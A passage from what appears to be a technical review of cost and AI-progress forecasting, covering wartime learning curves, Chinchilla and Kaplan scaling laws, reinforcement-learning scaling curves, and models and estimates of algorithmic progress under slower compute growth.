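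In the labour data, for example, cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.201 a month and w was 0.217, so experience accounts for a fall of 0.217 × 0.201 = 0.044 a month. The time trend k adds 0.022, which is a third of the total fall of 0.066. The effect of the current month's production was close to zero in all three data sets.

| Data | Fall in cost per month | Exponent w without a time trend | Exponent w with a time trend | Share of the fall due to time |
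|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 0.253 | 0.217 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 0.098 | 0.055 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 0.189 | 0.106 | 54% |

Experience and time therefore contributed about equally. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. Comparing the two columns of exponents shows the size of the bias Nordhaus warned about. An analyst who ignored the time trend would have overestimated the effect of extra production by 17% for labour hours and by nearly 80% for unit costs and contract prices.

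The separation between cumulative production and time is far from perfect. Their correlation was 59% for unit costs but above 80% in the other two data sets, which is still high, though lower than in the chemical industry, where comparable correlations all exceed 90%. The labour estimates are the most robust, since w was similar with and without a time trend for most individual products. In Nordhaus's data on American industries, the two estimates were practically unrelated. The estimates from contract prices are the least robust, because the effect of experience disappeared when the researchers gave each branch its own time trend, although the margin of error was wide enough to include the original estimate.

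The results also depend on how much experience factories are assumed to have had before the war. American firms had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and built about 300,000 during it, so Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer credited each model with prior experience equal to 20% of its wartime output. Other assumptions often gave time a larger share, but they could not raise it above about 70% without using implausible figures.

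The time trend probably includes the effects of new machinery and military research, both of which expanded because of the war. A rate of 0.022 a month reduces labour hours per unit by 23% a year, while output per hour in American business grew by only about 2% to 3% a year in the decades after the war. Ordinary background progress can hardly explain that difference. If the trend does include these effects, the surge in demand lowered costs by more than the experience share suggests, because cumulative production does not measure them. A large peacetime order for one product, without the same investment, would probably not lower costs as much.

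Studies of single factories and shipyards show the same complication. Thompson (2001) collected better data on machinery in the yards that built Liberty cargo ships, and found that earlier researchers had credited workers' learning with gains that came mostly from more equipment. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped improving when the company scaled down production of the B-17 bomber, and rejected cumulative production as the cause of lower costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer did not find that pattern across their larger sample, but their average conceals large differences between products.

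### Progress without production

Costs can also fall without commercial production. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies that improved substantially in cost and performance before they reached the market. Because commercial production was zero, Wright's law in its usual form cannot forecast these improvements. They came from research, in which scientists and engineers created new materials, changed manufacturing processes and made features smaller. Funk later attributed most of the rapid improvements to new materials in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

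These cases are strong evidence against the idea that production drives all progress. They are weaker evidence for a time trend, because research has its own inputs. If laboratories had lost half their funding, a trend fitted to the earlier years might have failed, just as Moore's law would after a change in production. Funk and Magee also selected technologies that had improved, so we can't tell from their sample how often research succeeds without a market to support it.

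Energy technologies provide a more recent but less controlled test. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 2021 study that compared forecasts for six energy technologies, made by experts and by models based on Moore's and Wright's laws, with the costs that followed. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs fell. That result does not show which law failed or why. If subsidies had made production grow faster, a time trend such as Moore's law would have been too pessimistic. Wright's law would also have been too pessimistic if forecasters had assumed too little future production or estimated too small an exponent. Better research could have produced the same errors even if production had not changed pace.

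### How far a forecast should move

The wartime shares give a rough size for the correction. Take a product whose cost has been falling at a rate of 0.10 a year, and suppose the growth rate of its cumulative production halves or doubles. Only the part of the decline that comes from experience should change:

| Share of the decline due to time | New rate if growth halves | New rate if growth doubles |
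|---|---|---|
| 0% (Wright's law) | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 33% (wartime labour hours) | 0.067 | 0.167 |
| 54% (wartime contract prices) | 0.077 | 0.146 |
| 60% (wartime unit costs) | 0.080 | 0.140 |
| 100% (Moore's law) | 0.100 | 0.100 |

On these figures, halving the growth of cumulative production slows the fall in cost by a fifth to a third. Moore's law predicts no slowdown, while Wright's law predicts that costs will fall half as fast. After ten years, the cost would be 37% of its starting level under Moore's law, 61% under Wright's law and 45% to 51% using the wartime shares.

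The correction should also be gradual, because cumulative production responds slowly to a change in yearly output. If production has long grown at 0.32 a year and its growth suddenly drops to 0.16, cumulative production is still growing at 0.23 three years later and 0.21 after five. Wright's law therefore predicts that only part of the eventual slowdown in cost declines will appear in the first few years, so little change in the cost trend over that time would not be a reason to reject it.

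The wartime shares depend on how fast production was growing, so a forecaster should not simply apply them elsewhere. In the labour data, experience accounts for two thirds of the fall in cost because cumulative production was growing unusually fast, at 0.20 a month. With the same exponent and time trend but growth of only 0.05 a month, experience would account for one third and time for two thirds. A forecaster should instead carry over the exponent and the time trend, though both vary widely between products. Lafond and colleagues estimate an exponent of 0.38 for solar modules and 0.07 for wind turbines, so even if neither estimate had any of Nordhaus's bias, the same change in production growth should move a solar forecast about five times as far as a wind forecast.

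## The link from training compute to performance

Wartime records let economists separate the effect of production from the effect of time because output of different products rose and fell on different schedules. AI researchers create this kind of variation deliberately by training models of different sizes with the same design and on the same text. The resulting scaling law is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a trend fitted to thirty years of prices, but only under the conditions of the experiment.

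### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where L is again the pretraining loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens. The 1.69 estimates the irreducible loss E, and the other two terms are penalties for a finite model and for limited training. The formula takes its popular name from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, so the predicted loss is about 1.94.

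Training compute C is roughly 6 · N · D, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets less text. Write the two penalties as a/N^α and b/D^β, and replace D with C/(6N). As N grows, the penalty for model size shrinks and the penalty for limited data rises. Their sum is smallest when

α · a/N^α = β · b/D^β

The two penalties therefore stay in a constant ratio as the budget grows. That requires N to grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), and both penalties then fall at the same rate:

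L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent αβ/(α + β) is about 0.15. Doubling compute cuts the loss above the floor by 10%, and quadrupling compute cuts it by 19%. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much compute.

The relation between compute and loss does not include time. If compute grows 64-fold, the loss above the floor falls by 47%, whether the growth takes three years at fourfold a year or six years at twofold. A change in the pace of compute growth therefore changes when a laboratory reaches a given loss, but not how much compute it needs to get there.

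The constants depend on everything the experimenters held fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same basic network design, method of splitting text into tokens and mixture of text throughout, and no run in the analysis went through its data more than once. They also matched the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the model, to the length of the run. Developers usually change several of these things between one flagship model and the next, so the losses OpenAI has published do not fall on a single curve of this kind. Models of different sizes within one generation of a family such as Llama or Qwen come closer to doing so.

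### A theory based on skills

A formula that fits 400 models might still fail on the next one, and knowing the mechanism behind it would give more reason to trust it. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that predicting text takes a very large number of separate facts and skills, called quanta. In this model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most useful skills first. The usefulness of skills follows a power law: the k-th most useful skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+z), for some positive z.

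Suppose each skill reduces the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. A network with the n most common skills still makes avoidable errors on tokens that need a rarer one, so its loss above the floor is proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills it lacks. Adding up k^−(1+z) for every k above n gives approximately n^(−z)/z. Therefore

L − E ∝ n^(−z)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for parameters is z. The exponent for data follows from assuming that a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill. The skill of rank n appears about D · n^−(1+z) times in D tokens, so the rarest skill the network can learn has a rank proportional to D^(1/(1+z)), and the exponent for data is z/(1+z). Setting z to 0.34, Hoffmann's fitted exponent for parameters, gives a data exponent of 0.25, which is fairly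 close to the fitted value of 0.28 for such a simple theory.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 small puzzles. In each puzzle, the network receives a string of 100 bits and must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with z = 0.4. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, at a certain size or amount of training, and generally learned the common puzzles first. The average loss over all 500 puzzles fell smoothly, roughly as the theory predicts.

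The evidence from real language models was weaker. Loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 across the six smaller Pythia models, but the seventh and largest did not fit this trend. To estimate how often the models use each skill, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same parts of the network. Group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, whereas the theory implied −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with any exponent from about 0.04 to 0.44, including both Pythia's and Hoffmann's. Predictions of most individual tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump. The theory can explain this if most tokens draw on many skills, but Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

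If the theory is right, the exponent comes from z, a property of the data, so training on a different mixture of text could change it. A design that stores each skill in half as many parameters would change only the constant in front. The pace of scaling would change neither, because a network that learns its millionth skill in 2028 has the same loss as one that learns it in 2027. The theory also suggests why a smooth loss curve is a poor guide to any particular ability. To forecast an ability, a researcher would need to know how often that skill helps to predict the training text.

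Sharma and Kaplan derived a power law without assuming discrete skills, by treating learning as the approximation of a smooth function. If the data vary in d independent directions, halving the distance between the points a network has fitted takes 2^d times as many points. The error therefore falls as a power of N, with an exponent proportional to 1/d. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) combines discrete skills with smooth approximation, and the slower of the two processes sets the exponent. It suggests that networks learn many skills gradually in parallel. The theories disagree about what a network learns, but in all of them the exponent depends on the data and not on when the network is trained.

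### An early mistake about how to spend compute

Hoffmann's formula corrected an earlier one by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reported precise power laws that held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, where C is training compute. By that estimate, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents in three ways and got 0.46 to 0.50 for model size and 0.50 to 0.54 for data, so both should grow about equally.

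Developers had been building ever larger models, such as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, while training nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher on a model a quarter of the size, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. By the Chinchilla formula, a run that divided its compute well between model size and data could have reached Gopher's loss with about a quarter of Gopher's compute, an improvement equivalent to a year of fourfold compute growth.

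Chinchilla also beat forecasts based on dates. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted that the best model in June 2023 would have an average MMLU score of 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that score in March 2022, with no more compute than Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy partly to learning rates. Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. Well before the end of that schedule, a model's loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to finish at that point, so the results understated how well models can do with less text. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this helped lead Kaplan's team to conclude that model size should grow faster than data. They also noted that most of Kaplan's models were very small and that the curve bends slightly with scale.

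Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) later found a different explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets, then removed the gap between it and Hoffmann's by making three corrections: counting the computation in the network's last layer, changing how long the learning rate takes to build up at the start of a run, and tuning the training algorithm separately for each model size. They also found that careful decay of the learning rate, which Hoffmann's explanation had emphasised, was not essential.

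How the researchers counted parameters also mattered. Kaplan's team left out embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token. Embeddings are a trivial share of a large model, but they make up half of one with about 10 million other parameters and nearly all of the smallest models. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial results at the model sizes Kaplan's team had used, leaving out embeddings. A power law fitted to those results nonetheless had an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73. On logarithmic axes, the true relation curved slightly over that range, so the straight line fitted to it was wrong for larger models.

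Good fits can mislead in the same way whenever researchers vary the inputs too little. If every model in an experiment gets the same number of tokens per parameter, N and D rise in proportion, and researchers cannot separate their effects, just as they cannot separate compute from time when compute grows steadily. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to such experiments and tested them on models with other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation in loss and Kaplan's formula 50%, though Kaplan's result was low partly because the search for the best constants had stalled in some fits.

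The formula may also be too simple. Chinchilla adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited data, so extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In Kaplan's formula, model size and data interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's interaction. On a full grid of model sizes and data sizes, the combined formula and Chinchilla's fit almost equally well, and Chinchilla's error on the most distant predictions was only 6% larger. When the formulas were fitted to an L-shaped part of the grid, that error was six times the combined formula's. No formula was best in every comparison, and a modified Chinchilla formula made the best distant predictions from the full grid.

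If a compute slowdown changes how laboratories split compute between parameters and data, forecasters need a formula tested at ratios other than the usual one.

### Two curves through the same points

Much of the recent growth in training compute has gone into reinforcement learning, where performance usually means a test score instead of a loss. Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve. A log-linear law adds the same number of points for each doubling of compute:

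R = R₀ + B · ln(C/C₁)

Here R is the score, R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, and B and C₁ are fitted constants. A log-sigmoid law rises in an S-shape on the same axes and levels off at a ceiling M:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀)/(1 + (C₂/C)^s)

In this formula, C₂ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s sets how steep the rise is. The log-linear law cannot hold forever, since no score can exceed 100%, but it might hold for as long as a forecaster needs it to.

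In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two separate runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and one on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted a log-linear law and a log-sigmoid law to the first 200 training steps, then continued to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Within the fitted range, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. Beyond it, which law predicted better depended on the training problems. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the run that included coding levelled off, as the log-sigmoid law predicted.

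The gap between the two laws' predictions can grow quickly beyond the fitted range. For the mathematics-only run, the two laws fit scores on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, about equally well (R² values of 0.982 and 0.981). With the fitted constants, both laws predict a score of 32.5% at 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), close to the end of the fitted range. At 6,000 GPU-hours, the log-linear law predicts a score 2 points higher than the log-sigmoid law does. At 30,000, the log-linear law predicts 46% and the log-sigmoid law predicts 36%.

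Cheng and colleagues also explain why both laws fit. In their simplified model, reinforcement learning makes a network more likely to choose good strategies that it could already use. Either law approximates this process well over a short stretch of training, with an error that shrinks with the square of the stretch's length. Both laws should therefore fit closely, and a close fit is no evidence about which will hold at ten times the compute. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

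The pace of compute growth affects forecasts even though neither law includes time as a variable. If compute for this kind of training doubles in the coming year, a forecaster who picks the wrong curve will be off by about 2 points on the AIME. If it grows tenfold, the error will be about 10 points. The faster compute grows, the further a forecast for a given date extrapolates beyond the data behind it.

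### Innovations that pay off more at scale

The idea of effective compute works best if innovations do not change the exponent of the scaling law. Researchers have generally assumed that new network designs leave the exponent unchanged, although the comparison of modern models with older LSTMs had already cast doubt on this. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that some changes to the standard transformer also raise the exponent.

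In their most successful design, the network starts training with fewer layers. Partway through, the researchers copy its middle layers and train the copies separately, so that the network spends compute on depth only when it can use it. They compared designs by how much compute a standard transformer needs to reach the same loss:

| Design | Advantage at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
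| More layers from the start, standard connections | about 1.08x | about 1.08x |
| Standard depth, rescaled signals between blocks of layers | 1.12x | 1.25x |
| Rescaled signals and extra layers added during training | 1.30x | 1.55x |

If a design's advantage grows with compute, the scaling law's exponent has improved, whereas a fixed advantage means that only the constant has. The extrapolation passed one test, in which Chen and colleagues trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model of the design with the growing advantage, using eight times the largest compute in the fit. The model's loss was 0.03 lower than the curve predicted. They project an advantage of 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOP, but that much compute is about 8,000 times what their largest run used.

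This one innovation has only a small effect on a forecast of a compute slowdown. On a second set of text, its advantage grows from 1.6 times at 10²⁰ FLOP to 2.7 times at 10²⁵, or about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grew more slowly, developers would lose a little of that gain as well as the compute itself. With many such innovations, the losses would add up, and a forecaster who treated algorithmic progress as independent of compute would underestimate the slowdown's effect on performance.

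Estimates of the exponent also depend on careful tuning. Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately. When they instead trained the design with rescaled signals using the settings tuned for a standard transformer, its improved exponent disappeared. They also refitted the best number of tokens per parameter, which did not drift with scale, as in Hoffmann's experiments. This ratio was about 5 for their standard transformer, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

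Some extrapolations have been less accurate. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, compared two training recipes with five runs each, using up to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One recipe did better in these small runs, and fitted power laws predicted that the other would overtake it at 4 to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The other recipe overtook it at 2 to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the predicted compute. One recipe deviated from its fitted curve within a tenfold increase in compute, and the other within a thirtyfold increase. Xiao contrasts this with OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which described accurate predictions from runs with a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the compute but didn't give enough detail for others to see why they worked.

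### Curves with bends

A single power law cannot represent some scaling curves. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes how performance often stays near its starting level at first and only gradually begins to follow a power law.

Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, it is

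L = E + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

where x is the input, such as compute, and d is the scale at which the break occurs. Far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. Far above d, the bracket behaves like (x/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds another bracket.

Caballero and colleagues report that the formula both fits past data and extrapolates accurately. The fit is less impressive than it sounds, since they acknowledge that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve. And a sharp break beyond the largest run barely affects results at smaller scales, so no formula can locate the break from those results.

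Another option is to let the exponent change continuously. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models that predict what a robot will see after it moves, with up to 8 billion parameters. Their errors followed

L = E + A · C^(α − γ·ln C)

On logarithmic axes, this is a parabola instead of a straight line, with slope α − 2γ · ln C. Adding the constant γ let Zholus and colleagues predict errors well beyond the fitted range, but because the slope changes with C, an elasticity measured on small models is wrong for large ones.

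The faster compute grows, the sooner it reaches a bend in the scaling curve. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and the exponent falls from 0.15 to 0.10 once compute reaches 100 times its present level. After about 3.3 years, loss above the floor would fall by 13% a year instead of 19%. If compute only doubled each year, the same bend would arrive after 6.6 years. In either case, measuring the size of the bend requires training runs on both sides of it.

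## The link from research effort to better algorithms

A scaling law based only on compute describes a single training recipe, but developers keep changing the recipe. Effective compute is A · C, where C is compute and A is a multiplier that rises whenever researchers find a better network design, training method or set of data. Much of that research uses the same kinds of chips as training. So when compute growth slows, growth in A may slow too, and a forecaster needs to know by how much and how soon.

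### An equation for research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a simple model of how research produces ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI, and Whitfill and colleagues use a version in which computing power is the only input to research:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left side is how much A improves per year, and c is a constant. E is experimental compute, the computing power that laboratories spend on testing ideas, as opposed to the final training run of a product. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. (E and β have nothing to do here with the loss floor and the data exponent in the Chinchilla formula.)

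The exponent λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to experimental compute. If λ is 1, doubling experimental compute doubles a year's progress. If λ is 0.3, the same doubling increases progress by only 23%, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work or have already run the most promising tests.

The exponent 1 − β describes how past discoveries affect new ones. At β = 0, a fixed research effort improves A by the same percentage every year. When β is positive, ideas get harder to find, and the same effort yields a smaller percentage improvement each year. A negative β would mean that progress speeds up even with fixed effort, but Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms have not found this.

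Dividing both sides by A gives an equation for g, the growth rate of A:

g = c · A^(−β) · E^λ

If E grows at a rate r, then g itself grows at the rate

λ · r − β · g

The first term is the boost from extra experiments, and the second is the drag from having used up the easier ideas. When g is low, the boost is larger and g rises, which increases the drag. When g is high, the drag is larger and g falls. It settles where the two terms are equal:

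g* = (λ/β) · r

Suppose experimental compute grows fourfold a year (r = 1.39) while A triples (g = 1.10). Then λ/β is 0.79. If compute growth slows to a doubling each year, the growth rate of A will eventually halve to 0.55, so A will grow 1.7-fold a year.

If experimental compute stopped growing, progress would slow gradually, because researchers could still run as many experiments as before. With λ = 1, the growth rate of A in this example would fall from 1.10 to 0.46 after one year and 0.21 after three.

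Steady progress therefore requires growing effort whenever β is positive. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, which found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Moore's law predicts the number of components on a chip from the date alone, but chip makers kept to it by continually increasing their research effort. If λ/β were 5 for chips, doubling the number of components every two years would require research effort to grow by about 7% a year, or sixteenfold over 40 years. A forecaster who extrapolated Moore's law would have been implicitly assuming that this growth in research would continue.

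### How long a change takes to show

A depends on all the research that came before, so it responds slowly to a change in compute, much as cumulative production responds slowly to a change in yearly output. The equation for g can be rearranged to show how slowly:

dg/dt = β · g · (g* − g)

Close to the long-run rate, the gap between g and g* shrinks at a rate of about β · g*, which equals λ · r. Its half-life is therefore

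ln 2 / (λ · r)

Here r is the new growth rate of experimental compute, so the adjustment takes longer after a slowdown than after a speed-up. The exponent β affects the final value of g but not the half-life.

The table continues the example in which A has been tripling every year. Its last column shows how much A grows in the three years after growth in experimental compute slows from fourfold to twofold. Without the slowdown, A would have grown 27-fold.

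| λ | Half-life, compute 4x a year | Half-life, compute 2x a year | Growth of A in three years after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant adjustment | none | none | 5.2x |
| 1 | 6 months | 12 months | 8.5x |
| 0.4 | 1.3 years | 2.5 years | 13x |
| 0.3 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 14x |

A forecast that assumes instant adjustment is too pessimistic after a slowdown. At λ = 0.3, it underestimates A by a factor of 2.7 after three years. If training compute is also doubling each year, the forecast reaches the true level of effective compute about 10 months late. At λ = 1, the delay is about 5 months. After a speed-up, the forecast is too optimistic.

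Whitfill and colleagues ignore the adjustment in their time-horizon forecasts, arguing that its half-life is "on the order of months" while compute grows so fast. That is reasonable if λ is near 1, but less so if it is much lower. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses an elasticity of 0.4 for researchers, in line with its survey of earlier estimates for research in general. If the elasticity for experimental compute is similar, a slowdown could take several years to have its full effect on algorithms.

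From years of steady growth, researchers can estimate only the ratio λ/β, not λ itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms and research inputs both grew about threefold a year, which gives a ratio of 1. Both λ = β = 1 and λ = β = 0.3 fit that ratio, but adjustment takes more than three times as long with the second pair. To estimate λ by itself, researchers would need to see how g responds when the growth of research inputs changes.

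### People as well as chips

The equation leaves out researchers. Some evidence supports putting compute first. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 151 deep learning models for two computer vision tasks and estimated that a firm doing this kind of research would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models.

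In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace E with the combination E^(1−α) · L^α, where L is the amount of human research labour. The long-run growth rate of A becomes

g* = (λ/β) · [(1−α) · r + α · n]

where n is the growth rate of research labour. If α is a third and staff grow 2.5-fold a year throughout, slowing experimental compute from fourfold to twofold growth lowers g* by 38% instead of 50%. If laboratories also hire more slowly, the figure moves back towards 50%.

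### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers estimate A indirectly, as the part of the improvement in performance that compute does not explain, so the estimate is sensitive to how they model everything else.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that compute requirements halve every eight months, using 231 results on three standard collections of text. They took the Chinchilla formula and multiplied parameters and data by factors that grow exponentially with the date. They then compared about 90 versions of the model by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. With updated data, the interval around their estimate widened to 2–22 months.

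Extending the central estimate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000-fold figure too literally, since they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They also assumed in their formula that algorithmic progress depends only on the date, so it would predict the same yearly gain even if compute stopped growing.

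Ho, Denain and colleagues used scores from many benchmarks instead of loss. Their model was

capability = k · ln C + b

where C is training compute, k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Their three estimates of k from Llama models average 0.168. Among the most capable models from all developers, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives a growth rate of 1.77, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

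Small errors in k change that result a lot. Estimates from the Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold yearly gain, those from the Llama 3.1 models give a twentyfold gain, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues also looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, which gave estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold. This method can go badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which would be a yearly gain of more than 200 million-fold.

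*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a further problem with estimates from published models. If the laboratories with better algorithms in a given year also train with more compute, a regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they train with less compute, it overestimates progress. Whitfill's summary, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, reports an error of up to a factor of 4 in a simple simulation, and weak evidence that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues overestimated progress by a factor of 9.

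Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews these estimates and offers a best guess for all of training, including the stages after pretraining:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining | 2.8x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3.5x | 2x to 40x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 1x to 50x |
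| Epoch AI | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The ranges are so wide that a forecaster could hardly tell from these estimates whether algorithmic progress had slowed by half. The estimates consistently show fast progress, but that may not mean researchers have been making important discoveries at a rapid and steady pace.

### Savings that grow with scale

When an innovation saves more at larger scales, its measured benefit rises as laboratories scale up, even if nobody invents anything new. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and never improve their algorithms again. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times as large at 2025's scale as at 2018's, the usual methods will measure a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency over those seven years.

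*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested how much of the measured progress came about this way. Gundlach and colleagues first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters) or the method for tracking word order. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The savings also overlapped. The individual savings, including the one from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9.

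They then trained LSTMs with up to 20 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A Transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017 had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, so those improvements saved about the same share of compute at every scale.

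The correction of Kaplan's scaling law also matters more at larger scales, because Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data goes further wrong as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from the Chinchilla formula and extended all their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Source of the saving | Factor at 2023 scale |
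|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving might be only 20-fold. The reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small innovations that the experiments left out could explain the gap.

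By the same extrapolation, switching to the Transformer already reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017. Only the increase in savings since then depended on larger training runs, so less than 88% of algorithmic progress would have disappeared without growth in compute.

A small formula separates the two parts. If an innovation's saving grows as C^m, where C is training compute, then measured algorithmic progress is

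growth of A = new ideas + m · (growth of C)

This has the same form as Nordhaus's equation for falling costs, and steady growth in compute likewise makes its two terms hard to tell apart. Here, though, the usual error is to attribute an effect of compute to the passage of time. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of a modern Transformer over an LSTM grows by 63% a year when training compute grows 4.1-fold, which implies that m is about 0.35. If compute only doubled each year, the advantage would grow by 27%, so measured progress would fall by more than half even if the research didn't change.

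The choice of baseline matters just as much. The Transformer in that calculation used a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each token. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, this design saves a factor of about 2 at any scale, so yearly progress measured against that baseline is zero. A growth rate measured against LSTMs is therefore the wrong one for forecasting how much better next year's models will be than this year's.

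### How well the explanation holds up

The main weakness of the estimate for modern models is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Epoch AI, replying to an earlier version of the paper, objected that the estimate extends the fitted lines across about five orders of magnitude. A slightly better exponent for LSTMs would shrink the estimate considerably. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way. But they acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to train Transformers and far less time on large LSTMs, which might scale better with more careful tuning.

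Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had looked for the same effect in published results and found little sign of it. When they let the exponents of their scaling law drift over time, the estimated drift was close to zero. This is weak evidence against Gundlach's account, because versions with changing exponents predicted the held-out results almost as well as the preferred version.

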